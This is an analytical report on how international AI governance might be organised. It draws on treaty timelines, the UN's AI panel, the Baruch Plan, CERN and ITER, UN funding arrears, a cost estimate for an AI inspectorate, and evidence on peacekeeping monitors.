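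Framework treaties are another way to save time. States first agree on general aims and a secretariat, and add binding limits later. They adopted a framework convention to protect the ozone layer in March 1985 and a protocol limiting the chemicals that damage it in September 1987. The protocol took effect in January 1989, three years and nine months after the framework was adopted. That is about the best case there is, and it took almost exactly as long as founding the IAEA. Limits on emissions took longer. States negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months, finishing in 1992, but the first binding cuts, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. A framework on AI could probably be ready within two years, but states would still have to negotiate the limits, which are the part they disagree about.

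### What the UN already hosts on AI

The quickest route is to set up a body without a treaty. In September 2024 the UN's members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI. They spent the next 11 months settling the terms, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. This created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which has power over anyone. The Panel published its first report in July 2026, about 21 months after the original decision, which is fast by UN standards.

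The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They are to produce one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs as they see fit, by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution excludes military AI. It gives the Panel no right to inspect a data centre, demand information from a company or test a model, so the Panel depends on what others choose to publish.

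Opposition sharpened when the General Assembly had to approve the Panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for a recorded vote in February 2026 and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. So the United States could not stop the UN from hosting a panel, although it could veto action by the Security Council.

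The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and finished their report in three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They could work this quickly partly because they were summarising existing research. The report warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists the second Dialogue for May 2027 in New York, and the next annual report is due for that meeting. At the faster rate the Panel cites, AI systems would go through two or three doublings between the two reports. The thematic briefs help to fill the gap between reports.

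Both bodies have limited funding. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. In its report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, and says it could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report gives no amounts or conditions for these gifts and no declarations of the members' interests. They don't claim that anyone has captured the Panel, but the resolution calls for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency", and naming donors without giving amounts is a weak way of doing that.

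The staffing is also a compromise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN system. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. The people who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the Panel on the content of its reports. Governments also failed to agree on detailed working methods and left the resolution vague. In the equivalent bodies on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides the rules. The vagueness probably made the Panel quicker to create, but it leaves more room for disputes over who controls the Panel.

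The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Stokel-Walker reported more than 3,000 participants at the first one, in July 2026. The Dialogue's formal output is a summary by its two co-chairs. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which falls short of negotiating an agreement. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres announced several further initiatives at the first Dialogue, including a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build AI skills. He is about to leave office, so his successor will have to carry them out.

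Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review them and perhaps give them "more teeth" is in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a new resolution at any time, but an inspectorate would need a treaty or the consent of each state it inspected. The UN could readily provide meetings and a secretariat for an AI agreement, and it already does similar work.

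### The Baruch Plan

Some proposals would have an international body build the technology itself. The United States made the boldest proposal of this kind in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

The Baruch Plan grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published in March 1946. The committee concluded that inspectors could not make the world safe if governments went on running their own nuclear programmes. It proposed that an international authority own or operate every dangerous activity, including the plants that produce material for bombs, and license and inspect the rest. This would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority may run an enrichment plant, any national enrichment plant is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owners intend.

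Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a version of this proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. The new authority would also control the world's supplies of uranium and thorium. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no country could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had.

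Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer within days. He wanted to reverse the order of the steps, starting with a treaty that banned nuclear weapons and required all existing ones to be destroyed within three months, and only then creating a system of controls. In 1947 the Soviet Union also proposed inspections of national programmes, which the United States and its allies rejected as inadequate. The Commission gave up after some 200 sessions in 1949, the same year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

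Each side had reason to distrust the order of steps the other proposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have handed over its uranium and stopped its research while the United States still had bombs, and it would have had to trust an authority in which Western countries would probably have a majority. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The Soviet Union also objected strongly to losing its veto, but dropping that clause would probably not have saved the American plan, because Stalin had ordered his own crash programme in August 1945 and had no intention of giving it up.

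*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One of them, Boudreaux, argues that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Chinese leaders could be similarly suspicious of an American offer to put AI under international control while American companies are ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the episode, noting that the shock of the bomb led leaders between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A similar shock from AI might open a similar period. The last one ended without an agreement, which is a reason to have a workable plan ready beforehand.

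### What CERN and ITER cost

CERN shows that governments can run a first-class laboratory together. Twelve European states founded it, and about 25 now belong. Each state has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. CERN's budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, or around $1.6 billion. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was approved in 1994 and first circulated a beam in 2008, about three years late. An electrical fault then shut it down for more than a year.

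The ITER fusion project is a closer parallel to an AI project, because its members include rivals: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the idea at their Geneva summit in 1985. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, and the partners spent another two years arguing over whether to build in France or Japan. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. Members contribute mostly components rather than cash, so that each member's industry gets a share of the work. As a result, parts from several continents have to fit together. The partners once hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but they now plan to begin research in 2034 and to use full fusion fuel in 2039. The cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Spread over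 the 27 years from 2007 to the planned start of research, €20 billion is about €740 million a year.

Russia stayed in the ITER fusion project after invading Ukraine in 2022, which suggests that rivals can keep up technical cooperation through a serious crisis, at least where the results are decades away and have little military use.

Spending on AI is far larger than CERN's budget. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, and much of this was for AI data centres. CERN's annual budget would cover less than one day of that spending. OpenAI raised $110 billion, nearly 70 times CERN's annual budget, in a single private funding round in February 2026, according to a source listed by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

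### The arguments over a joint AI project

The most ambitious proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. Its members would build one highly secure laboratory to develop advanced AI, ban such work everywhere else, and share the benefits among themselves. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have likewise revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, while admitting that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

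The best argument for a joint project is that it would remove the reason to hurry. A company or country that fears losing a race may release a system without testing it properly, and in one of the models in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A single laboratory would have no competitor to beat, so it could stop for a year if a test went badly. Countries that could never build frontier AI themselves would also get a share of it, which gives them a reason to sign. The ban would also be simpler to check, by Acheson and Lilienthal's reasoning, because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a violation.

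Cost is the most obvious objection, though perhaps not the most serious. Governments have never paid for a joint laboratory near this scale, but they might not have to match what companies spend. Companies spend much of that money competing with one another and serving customers, and a project without rivals could work more slowly with fewer chips. Governments could also bring existing company data centres into the project, although the owners would expect compensation and would probably go to court. All of this holds only if the ban works, because a joint laboratory that still had to compete with private companies would have to match their spending or fall behind.

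Secrecy is a deeper problem. CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory for advanced AI could not publish its results, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. It would have to keep secrets while employing staff from rival states. Hatz reports Ord's argument that Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime American bomb project, and that key ideas from a future AI project would leak in the same way. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation suggests that cooperating on more complex technology requires each side to reveal more, and so to trust more. Members could also leave. The United States gained no weapon when it left ITER, but a country that left an AI laboratory with its methods might gain a decisive lead.

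Such a laboratory would also concentrate power. The Panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and a world monopoly would be more concentrated still. Supporters can fairly answer that a few companies already have this power, and that a body answerable to many governments would be better than a board answerable to investors. But the companies compete, and governments can regulate them. It isn't clear who could restrain the only laboratory in the world if its governing council misused it. The council's voting rules would be as contentious as Baruch's clause on the veto, because the United States would be unlikely to accept one vote among 25 and other countries would be unlikely to let it have a veto.

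A laboratory limited to safety research would avoid much of this. It would need less money, it could publish most of its findings, and it would have no monopoly. Nabil thinks like-minded, technologically advanced countries would run such a centre better than the UN could, or that companies and research institutions might run it with government funding. He is probably right about speed, since a dozen countries that already trust one another could start without waiting for the rest. The centre would still need access to the most capable models, which companies own, and it would not slow the race between the United States and China.

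## Can such a body count on being paid?

Most intergovernmental bodies depend on assessed contributions, the shares of a budget that members are legally obliged to pay. Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to bear the UN's expenses as the General Assembly divides them, so no government may lawfully decide to pay less, though many do. The United States and China account for nearly half of what members owe, and the United States paid nothing in 2025. An AI inspectorate funded the same way would rely most on these two countries, which it would also have the most reason to inspect.

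### How the UN divides the cost

The UN charges each country based on its "capacity to pay". The formula takes account of national income, population and external debt, according to Pew Research Center's *How the United Nations is funded, and who pays the most* (2025). The General Assembly revises the resulting scale every three years. Each member pays at least 0.001% of the regular budget (about $34,500 in 2026) and at most 22%. Only the United States is rich enough to reach that ceiling. China, which paid about 1% in 2000, comes next with 20%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

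Peacekeeping has its own budget and payment scale, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra. The American share is about 27%, but in most years since the 1990s US law has capped the country's peacekeeping payments at 25%, so its debt grows even when relations are good.

A large debtor can gain from not paying, which is partly how the United States got the ceiling permanently lowered. The ceiling stood at 25% until 2000. Del Valle's *Trump heads to annual UN meeting facing billions in unpaid dues* recalls that Senator Jesse Helms blocked American contributions in the late 1990s to force reforms. Congress then offered to pay off $926 million of the debt in stages if the UN met certain conditions, including a lower ceiling, and the General Assembly cut it to 22%.

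### The penalty for not paying

The UN Charter's only penalty for arrears, in Article 19, is that a member loses its General Assembly vote once it owes two full years of dues. The penalty doesn't apply in the Security Council, so a permanent member could owe billions and keep its veto. A country can also miss almost two years of payments without penalty, then pay just enough to stay under the limit.

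In autumn 2026, the United States was close to owing two years of dues, the point at which a UN member loses its vote. Two years of its dues come to roughly $4.5 billion (about $1.6 billion for the regular budget and $2.9 billion for peacekeeping), and it still owed more than $4 billion after a large payment in September. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, expected it to lose its vote in January unless it paid more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. Venezuela has already lost its vote over a much smaller debt, about $38 million to the regular budget, because the limit depends on each member's own dues.

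In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East, and by 1964 it owed enough to lose its General Assembly vote under Article 19. The United States threatened to insist on the penalty. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly conducted almost its entire 1964–65 session without formal votes, and in August 1965 the United States gave way.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, did apply a similar rule to the United States. American law required the government to stop paying when UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, and the country lost its vote in 2013. It did not start paying again until it returned in 2023. One reason American officials gave for returning was that UNESCO was working on rules for AI and they wanted a say. So the prospect of a vote can persuade a government to pay, but only if it cares what the organisation decides.

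### The position in autumn 2026

The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. India gave the latest figures on unpaid dues in a statement to the Assembly's budget committee in October, as reported in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* and The Tribune's *Consistently paid its UN assessments in full, on time* (2026). The table also shows the previous year's figures, which the UN's head of management gave in United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*.

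| Budget | Unpaid, autumn 2025 | Unpaid, autumn 2026 | Who owed it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $1.87 billion | $1.46 billion | One state, over 90% |
| Peacekeeping | $3.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Two states, about 88% |
| Tribunals | $65 million | $87 million | Two states, over 80% |

The regular-budget debt is plainly owed by the United States, though India did not name the debtors. The United States paid nothing in 2025 and made a single payment of $160 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). In September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. The American government says it owes much less than the UN claims.

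China does pay, but late. Contributions are due within 30 days of the bill, and China paid its $641 million for the regular budget in September. Most members are more reliable, and 141 of the 193 had paid their regular dues in full by the end of that month, five more than a year earlier. But two countries are responsible for 42% of the budget, and small countries paying on time cannot fill the gap when those two do not.

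A late payment is almost as disruptive as a missing one, because salaries fall due every month. In 2024 the UN borrowed $250 million from its working capital fund to pay its staff in September, another $227 million from a special account in October, and $130 million from closed tribunals, and it still nearly ran out of cash in December. In May 2026 it had enough cash to cover its regular budget until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*. The September payments eased the shortage, but India warned in October that collections would have to stay strong.

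The UN has also cut its costs. By October the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica. Secretary-General Guterres proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, which he put at 1.2% below the approved level for 2026. The $3.45 billion approved for 2026 was evidently calculated on a different basis, since 1.2% less than that is $3.41 billion. He told members that greater efficiency could not make up for unstable income.

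An AI inspectorate inside this system would have to plan its year around when one or two governments chose to pay. Those governments could also target its funding directly. The United States has held back about $153 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. China has used the budget committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) describes how China, with Russian support, tried to cut human rights posts from the peacekeeping budget, but European and other delegations saved most of them. Either country could use the same methods against an AI inspection unit it disliked, without leaving the agreement or voting against it.

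### Refunds of money that never arrived

Until 2026, a 75-year-old UN rule made these shortages worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to members against a later bill. If the General Assembly approved a budget of 100 and billed members for 100, but they paid only 80, the UN could spend only 80. Its accounts then showed 20 as unspent, so it had to credit members with 20 that it had never received. Each member's credit was proportional to its share of the budget, even if it had not paid, so a country with a 22% share that had paid nothing still got a credit of 4.4.

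The next bill for the same budget would then be only 80. If members again left a fifth of it unpaid, the organisation would receive 64, count 36 as unspent, and reduce the following bill to 64. The real decline was slower, because the UN applied the credits about two years later and some debtors eventually paid, but each round still left the organisation with less cash to start the next.

In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN could not "return funds we never received", in a letter quoted in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says*. On 30 June the General Assembly changed the rule on unspent money for a four-year trial, so the UN now returns it only if it has the cash. If members pay 80 of a budget of 100 and the UN spends 75, they get back 5 instead of 25.

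The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, had expected to return $1.5 billion within a year, but after this change he expects to return about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported that the old rule would have taken $420 million from the regular budget alone in January 2027, more than a tenth of that year's money.

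However, the UN in the example still has only 80 to carry out a programme that costs 100. The change took away a reward for not paying but added no penalty, and it will lapse after four years unless the General Assembly renews it. It also doesn't help a country that wants to pay but can't, for example because sanctions obstruct its bank transfers. Russia's delegate pointed out that the resolution mentions this problem. Ramanathan compared the UN to a leaking boat that could now reach the shore for repairs. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) urges governments to look for new ways to hold debtors accountable, but the General Assembly would have to adopt them, and it backed down in 1965.

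### Separate inspectorates and members that leave

The IAEA and the OPCW have their own budgets, so a financial crisis at the UN does not leave them without money. Both budgets are small. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, of which roughly €160 million pays for nuclear verification. The OPCW spends about €80 to €90 million a year. Both bodies divide the cost among their member states using a version of the UN's scale for dues, and the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's budget.

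Their penalty for arrears is stricter than the UN's. A member that owes two years of dues loses its vote in the whole organisation, including on the board or council that judges violations. An AI agency could copy this rule, and a major power would probably care more about losing that vote than about losing one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly.

Both inspectorates have usually collected most of their dues, though often late. Since the 1980s the United States has paid many organisations only after its financial year begins in October, nine months into theirs. The IAEA's main contributors also kept its budget from growing in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, while its workload increased. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries with chemical weapons pay for inspections of their own stockpiles. Some were slow to reimburse the OPCW, which contributed to a cash shortage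 that forced it to cut back inspections in 2001.

A separate organisation is also easier to leave. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, nearly half of them part of the UN, and the country completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) the same month. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and begun cutting nearly a quarter of its staff, even though its other members agreed to raise their dues by 20%. The WHO's lawyers maintain that the United States still owes its contributions for 2024 and 2025, as The Nation Thailand's *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt* (2026) reported, but they have no way to collect the money.

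Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW was on the list of 66, which is some evidence that even a government hostile to international organisations will keep paying for inspections it finds useful. But the United States mostly pays the IAEA to inspect other countries. The nuclear powers are among the agency's largest contributors, and its safeguards don't cover their weapons programmes. Iran, which has taken up much of the inspectors' attention, pays well under 1% of the agency's budget. The main contributors to an AI inspection body would be paying for inspections of their own companies.

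### Income from fees and levies

Some international bodies get their money from companies instead of governments. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, lets inventors begin seeking patents in more than 150 countries with a single application. The basic fee is about 1,330 Swiss francs, and inventors file around 275,000 applications a year. Fees for this and similar services provide roughly 95% of WIPO's income, so it could easily manage without any one government's contribution.

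WIPO can rely on fees because its customers want what it sells, but AI developers mostly do not want inspectors. They might pay for a certificate if they needed one to buy chips or sell their products, as some proposals for AI agreements would require, but the income would then depend on governments enforcing that requirement. WIPO also has tens of thousands of customers, and the largest, Huawei, files only 2–3% of applications, whereas a few companies do most frontier AI development.

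The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay victims of tanker spills, are a closer model because contributions are compulsory. Any company or public body has to contribute if, in one year, it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country. Governments report how much each one received, and the Funds' governing bodies set a rate per tonne to cover expected claims and running costs. The Funds then bill the companies directly, and very little goes unpaid. The system's weakness is that the Funds cannot bill a company if its government has not reported the figures. If a country repeatedly fails to report, the Funds can delay compensation to its authorities.

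For AI, the equivalent would be a charge per chip on anyone operating more than a certain number. But the United States never joined the Funds and has its own scheme for oil spills, and China has joined only on behalf of Hong Kong. The Funds can operate without them because Japan, India, South Korea and many European countries also import large amounts of oil. An AI levy could not work without the United States and China because they have most of the computing power.

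### What an AI inspectorate might cost

The cost depends mainly on how many sites the inspectors watch and how closely. For example, an inspectorate might assign three people to each of 150 data centres and chip factories, and also test the models of 15 developers. Staff at this kind of organisation cost perhaps $250,000 a year each, including pensions and allowances. People who can evaluate frontier models would cost more, because companies compete for them. The inspectorate would also need its own chips to rerun some of the jobs that developers declared.

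| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | 450 people at $250,000 | $113 million |
| Model evaluators | 10 per developer, 150 in all, at $600,000 | $90 million |
| Analysts, lawyers and managers | 200 people at $250,000 | $50 million |
| Equipment and travel | $500,000 per site | $75 million |
| Computing | 5,000 chips at $2.50 an hour | $110 million |
| Total | | About $440 million |

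This is close to the IAEA's whole regular budget. The number of sites is the least certain assumption. With 600 sites and everything else unchanged, the total would be about $1 billion. MIRI's draft treaty could well involve more than 600 sites, since it covers any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The cost would fall if the inspectors visited occasionally instead of staying.

Under the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would pay about $97 million of the $440 million and China about $88 million. These sums are small for either government, so a refusal to pay would have little to do with the expense, and making the inspectorate cheaper would not prevent it.

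A levy would also be a small burden. It could raise $440 million by taking 0.06% of the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026. If it were charged on ten million advanced chips instead, it would come to $44 a year per chip, compared with the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. A flat fee would be less fair. Fifteen developers splitting the bill equally would each owe about $29 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but a smaller company might struggle to pay.

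### The danger of depending on those inspected

If the companies pay for the inspectorate, the inspectors may hesitate to offend them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and could switch agencies. The agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. An AI developer should therefore never be able to choose its inspector. The same worry applies to the private auditors that some proposed agreements would use.

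A single public inspectorate avoids that competition, but money can still affect its work. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and every five years the agency negotiates the terms with the industry, including targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. Even so, the case suggests that the conditions attached to a fee may matter more than who pays it. AI developers would also have strong reasons to ask for deadlines, since a few weeks' delay can erase their lead over a competitor.

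Governments could reduce this danger by writing the levy formula into the treaty and collecting the money themselves, so that companies had nothing to negotiate with the inspectors. The levy should depend on how much computing power a company operates and never on what the inspectors find. Voluntary gifts from developers, including free computing power, are harder to defend because a company can stop giving them when it dislikes what the body does.

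None of this would help if a government turned against the inspectorate. A levy based on computing power would take about 75% of its income, or $330 million a year, from companies in the United States. Congress could forbid them to pay, as it has blocked payments to the UN. The best protection is probably to collect money early. A reserve of about $880 million would cover two years' costs, enough to keep the inspectorate working through a long dispute, and would equal 0.12% of those four companies' planned spending for 2026. Once the reserve ran out, companies elsewhere would have to pay four times as much to maintain the same budget, although the inspectors would have far less to do because American data centres would be closed to them.

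## What does peacekeeping show about placing outside monitors between rivals?

Peacekeepers do a job similar to the one many AI proposals would give inspectors. They stand between parties that distrust each other and report whether each is keeping its commitments. The UN has sent more than 70 peacekeeping missions since 1948, so researchers can compare conflicts that had outside monitors with conflicts that did not.

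### How a mission works

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. UN officials and member states improvised it during the Cold War, when the Security Council rarely agreed on using force. Three principles guide it:

- The main parties to the conflict must consent to the mission.
- The mission must be impartial. It holds every side to the same agreement, as a referee would, and may criticise one side for breaking it.
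- Peacekeepers may use force only to defend themselves or their mandate, which is the set of tasks the Council has given them.

Defending the mandate can include protecting civilians from an armed group. In 2013 the Council even let a brigade in the Democratic Republic of the Congo attack rebel groups, though it insisted that this set no precedent. But a mission can do little against a government that wants it to leave, because it needs that government's permission to land aircraft, bring in supplies and move around.

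The Security Council resolution that creates a mission sets its tasks, its maximum size and, in most cases, an end date no more than a year away, so the Council has to keep renewing the mission. The UN uses its peacekeeping budget to pay governments a little over $1,400 a month for each soldier they volunteer. Nepal, Rwanda, Bangladesh, India and Pakistan send the most, so the countries that authorise and finance a mission are mostly not the ones whose soldiers are at risk.

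### How monitors might prevent a war

A few hundred observers cannot stop an army that is determined to attack, but they can help two governments that both want peace to keep it. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) explains why cease-fires hold. Each side stops fighting on condition that the other does, and the prospect of retaliation deters both. The arrangement breaks down if one side sees an easy victory in attacking first, if either side wrongly believes that the other is about to attack, or if a stray patrol sets off a round of reprisals. Monitors can help with all three problems.

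Outside monitors make attacking harder and riskier, though only a little. A buffer force is in the way, and observers may notice preparations for a surprise attack. They can also tell the world who attacked, and the aggressor may then lose aid or diplomatic support. Fortna found little evidence for this last effect, partly because the UN has been reluctant to name aggressors. In 1965 UN observers in Kashmir reported to New York that Pakistan was behind guerrilla attacks across the cease-fire line. Secretary-General U Thant showed both governments a draft report. Pakistan objected, and Thant said nothing publicly because his priority was to end the fighting. India concluded that it could not rely on the UN and stopped cooperating fully with the observers.

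Monitors also reduce uncertainty. An attacker usually claims that the other side fired first, and a neutral investigator can check that claim. Accepting monitors also signals peaceful intent, because a government that plans to attack has more reason to refuse them.

Monitors' most important work may be preventing accidents from escalating. After a shooting incident, they can bring together local commanders who would otherwise not talk. A government can also file a complaint with them instead of ignoring the incident or shooting back. After El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969, the Organization of American States sent 33 observers and withdrew nearly all of them within six months. Clashes broke out, the observers returned, and the border calmed. They left again in 1971, and serious fighting resumed in 1976. Observers returned once more, and some stayed until the two governments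 took their dispute to the International Court of Justice. The border might have calmed for other reasons, but the timing suggests that the observers helped.

### What the statistics show

Comparing cease-fires with and without peacekeepers can mislead because of selection bias: the UN does not choose its missions at random. Fortna examined 48 cease-fires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. War eventually resumed in more than half of the cases with peacekeepers and in only a fifth of those without. Peacekeepers may go where peace is already fragile, just as people in hospital die more often than people at home mostly because they were already ill. The bias could also run the other way, if the UN picked easy cases where both sides had already decided to stop fighting.

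Fortna therefore first examined where peacekeepers go. They were most likely to go to wars that ended without a clear winner, which are also the most likely to restart. After controlling for how the war ended, its death toll, the two countries' history of conflict, the balance of power between them and several other factors, she estimated that the risk of another war was more than 85% lower with peacekeepers present. Unarmed monitors did almost as well as armed forces (85% against 90%), and the size of the mission made no measurable difference.

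These large effects come from a small data set. Nineteen of the 48 cases are from the Arab–Israeli wars, and controls can correct only for what a researcher can measure. A better test would use a factor that influences whether peace lasts only by affecting where peacekeepers go, but Fortna could not find one.

Civil wars show a similar pattern. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* covers 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars, 41 of them with peacekeepers. War resumed at nearly the same rate with peacekeepers (39%) as without (42%). But among conflicts since the Cold War that had no clear winner, it resumed in 8 of 23 cases with UN peacekeepers and 8 of 16 without. In a later book, Fortna concluded that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war. She discussed this finding with Legatis in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works* (2011).

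In *Do UN interventions cause peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti used matching to deal with selection bias. They compared conflicts where the UN intervened with similar ones where it did not, and left out any without a good match. They found that UN missions made peace last longer after a war but had no clear effect on wars still under way.

Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon did find an effect during wars, by counting peacekeepers instead of noting whether there were any. Their *United Nations peacekeeping and civilian protection in civil war* (2013) used monthly figures for African civil wars from 1991 to 2008, and its model predicts that combatants will kill about 106 civilians a month where there are no UN troops and fewer than two where there are 8,000. In *Beyond keeping peace* (2014), they estimated that 10,000 troops reduce battle deaths by about 70%.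 Matthew Kocher criticized the civilian figures in a 2014 re-analysis, and the three replied the next year, so the exact numbers are best treated with some caution.

Neither of their papers found a similar benefit from unarmed observers, although Fortna found that such observers helped a great deal between states. The difference makes sense because an army that learns of a violation can punish it itself, whereas civilians facing a militia need somebody to protect them.

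In *Evaluating the conflict-reducing effect of UN peacekeeping operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) tried to measure the total benefit of peacekeeping. They estimated how missions change the chance that a conflict starts, worsens, continues or returns, then simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the simulation, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates reduced major conflict by up to two thirds compared with no peacekeeping, and prevented about 150,000 deaths. That spending is roughly $15 billion a year, almost three times the recent budget. The simulation shows how much peacekeeping would matter if the underlying estimates are right, but it is not separate evidence that they are.

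Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that the link between peacekeeping and peace is strong despite well-known problems with the data. They want researchers to move on from asking whether peacekeeping works to studying how, when and why it does. Fortna was partly reviewing her own work, but other teams have reached similar results with different methods.

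Some critics accept that peacekeepers reduce violence but doubt that they help to settle anything. *Peacekeeping*, an essay in a Yale journal, dismisses as wishful thinking the idea that they make negotiations easier. Cyprus fits this view because the island is still divided, although UN troops have served there since 1964. Fortna's counterexample is the Sinai, where a second UN force kept the front quiet after the 1973 war while Egypt and Israel negotiated a peace treaty.

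### When peacekeepers failed

In Rwanda, UN monitors gave a warning and nobody acted on it. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there in early 1994 to support a peace agreement. In January their commander, Roméo Dallaire, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and plans to kill members of the Tutsi minority. He wanted to seize the weapons, but headquarters forbade it. The genocide began in April and killed more than 800,000 people. After extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

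In Bosnia, the UN Security Council promised protection it was unwilling to provide. In 1993 it declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas". The Secretary-General advised that deterring attacks on them would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council approved 7,600. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were guarding, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The promise may have made things worse, because it gave people a reason to stay in the town.

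Egypt was able to remove UN peacekeepers from its border with Israel just by asking them to leave. The force had patrolled the Egyptian side since shortly after the 1956 Suez war, and the border was much quieter than Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan. In May 1967 President Nasser withdrew his consent, and UN Secretary-General U Thant pulled the force out. It could not move to the Israeli side because Israel refused to host it. A few days later Egypt closed Israel's route to the Red Sea. Israel took the withdrawal and the closure as signs of a coming attack, and struck first on 5 June. Fortna argues that the peacekeepers must have constrained Nasser, or he would not have needed to remove them. He also could not remove them secretly, so their departure warned Israel, but in this case the warning helped to start the war.

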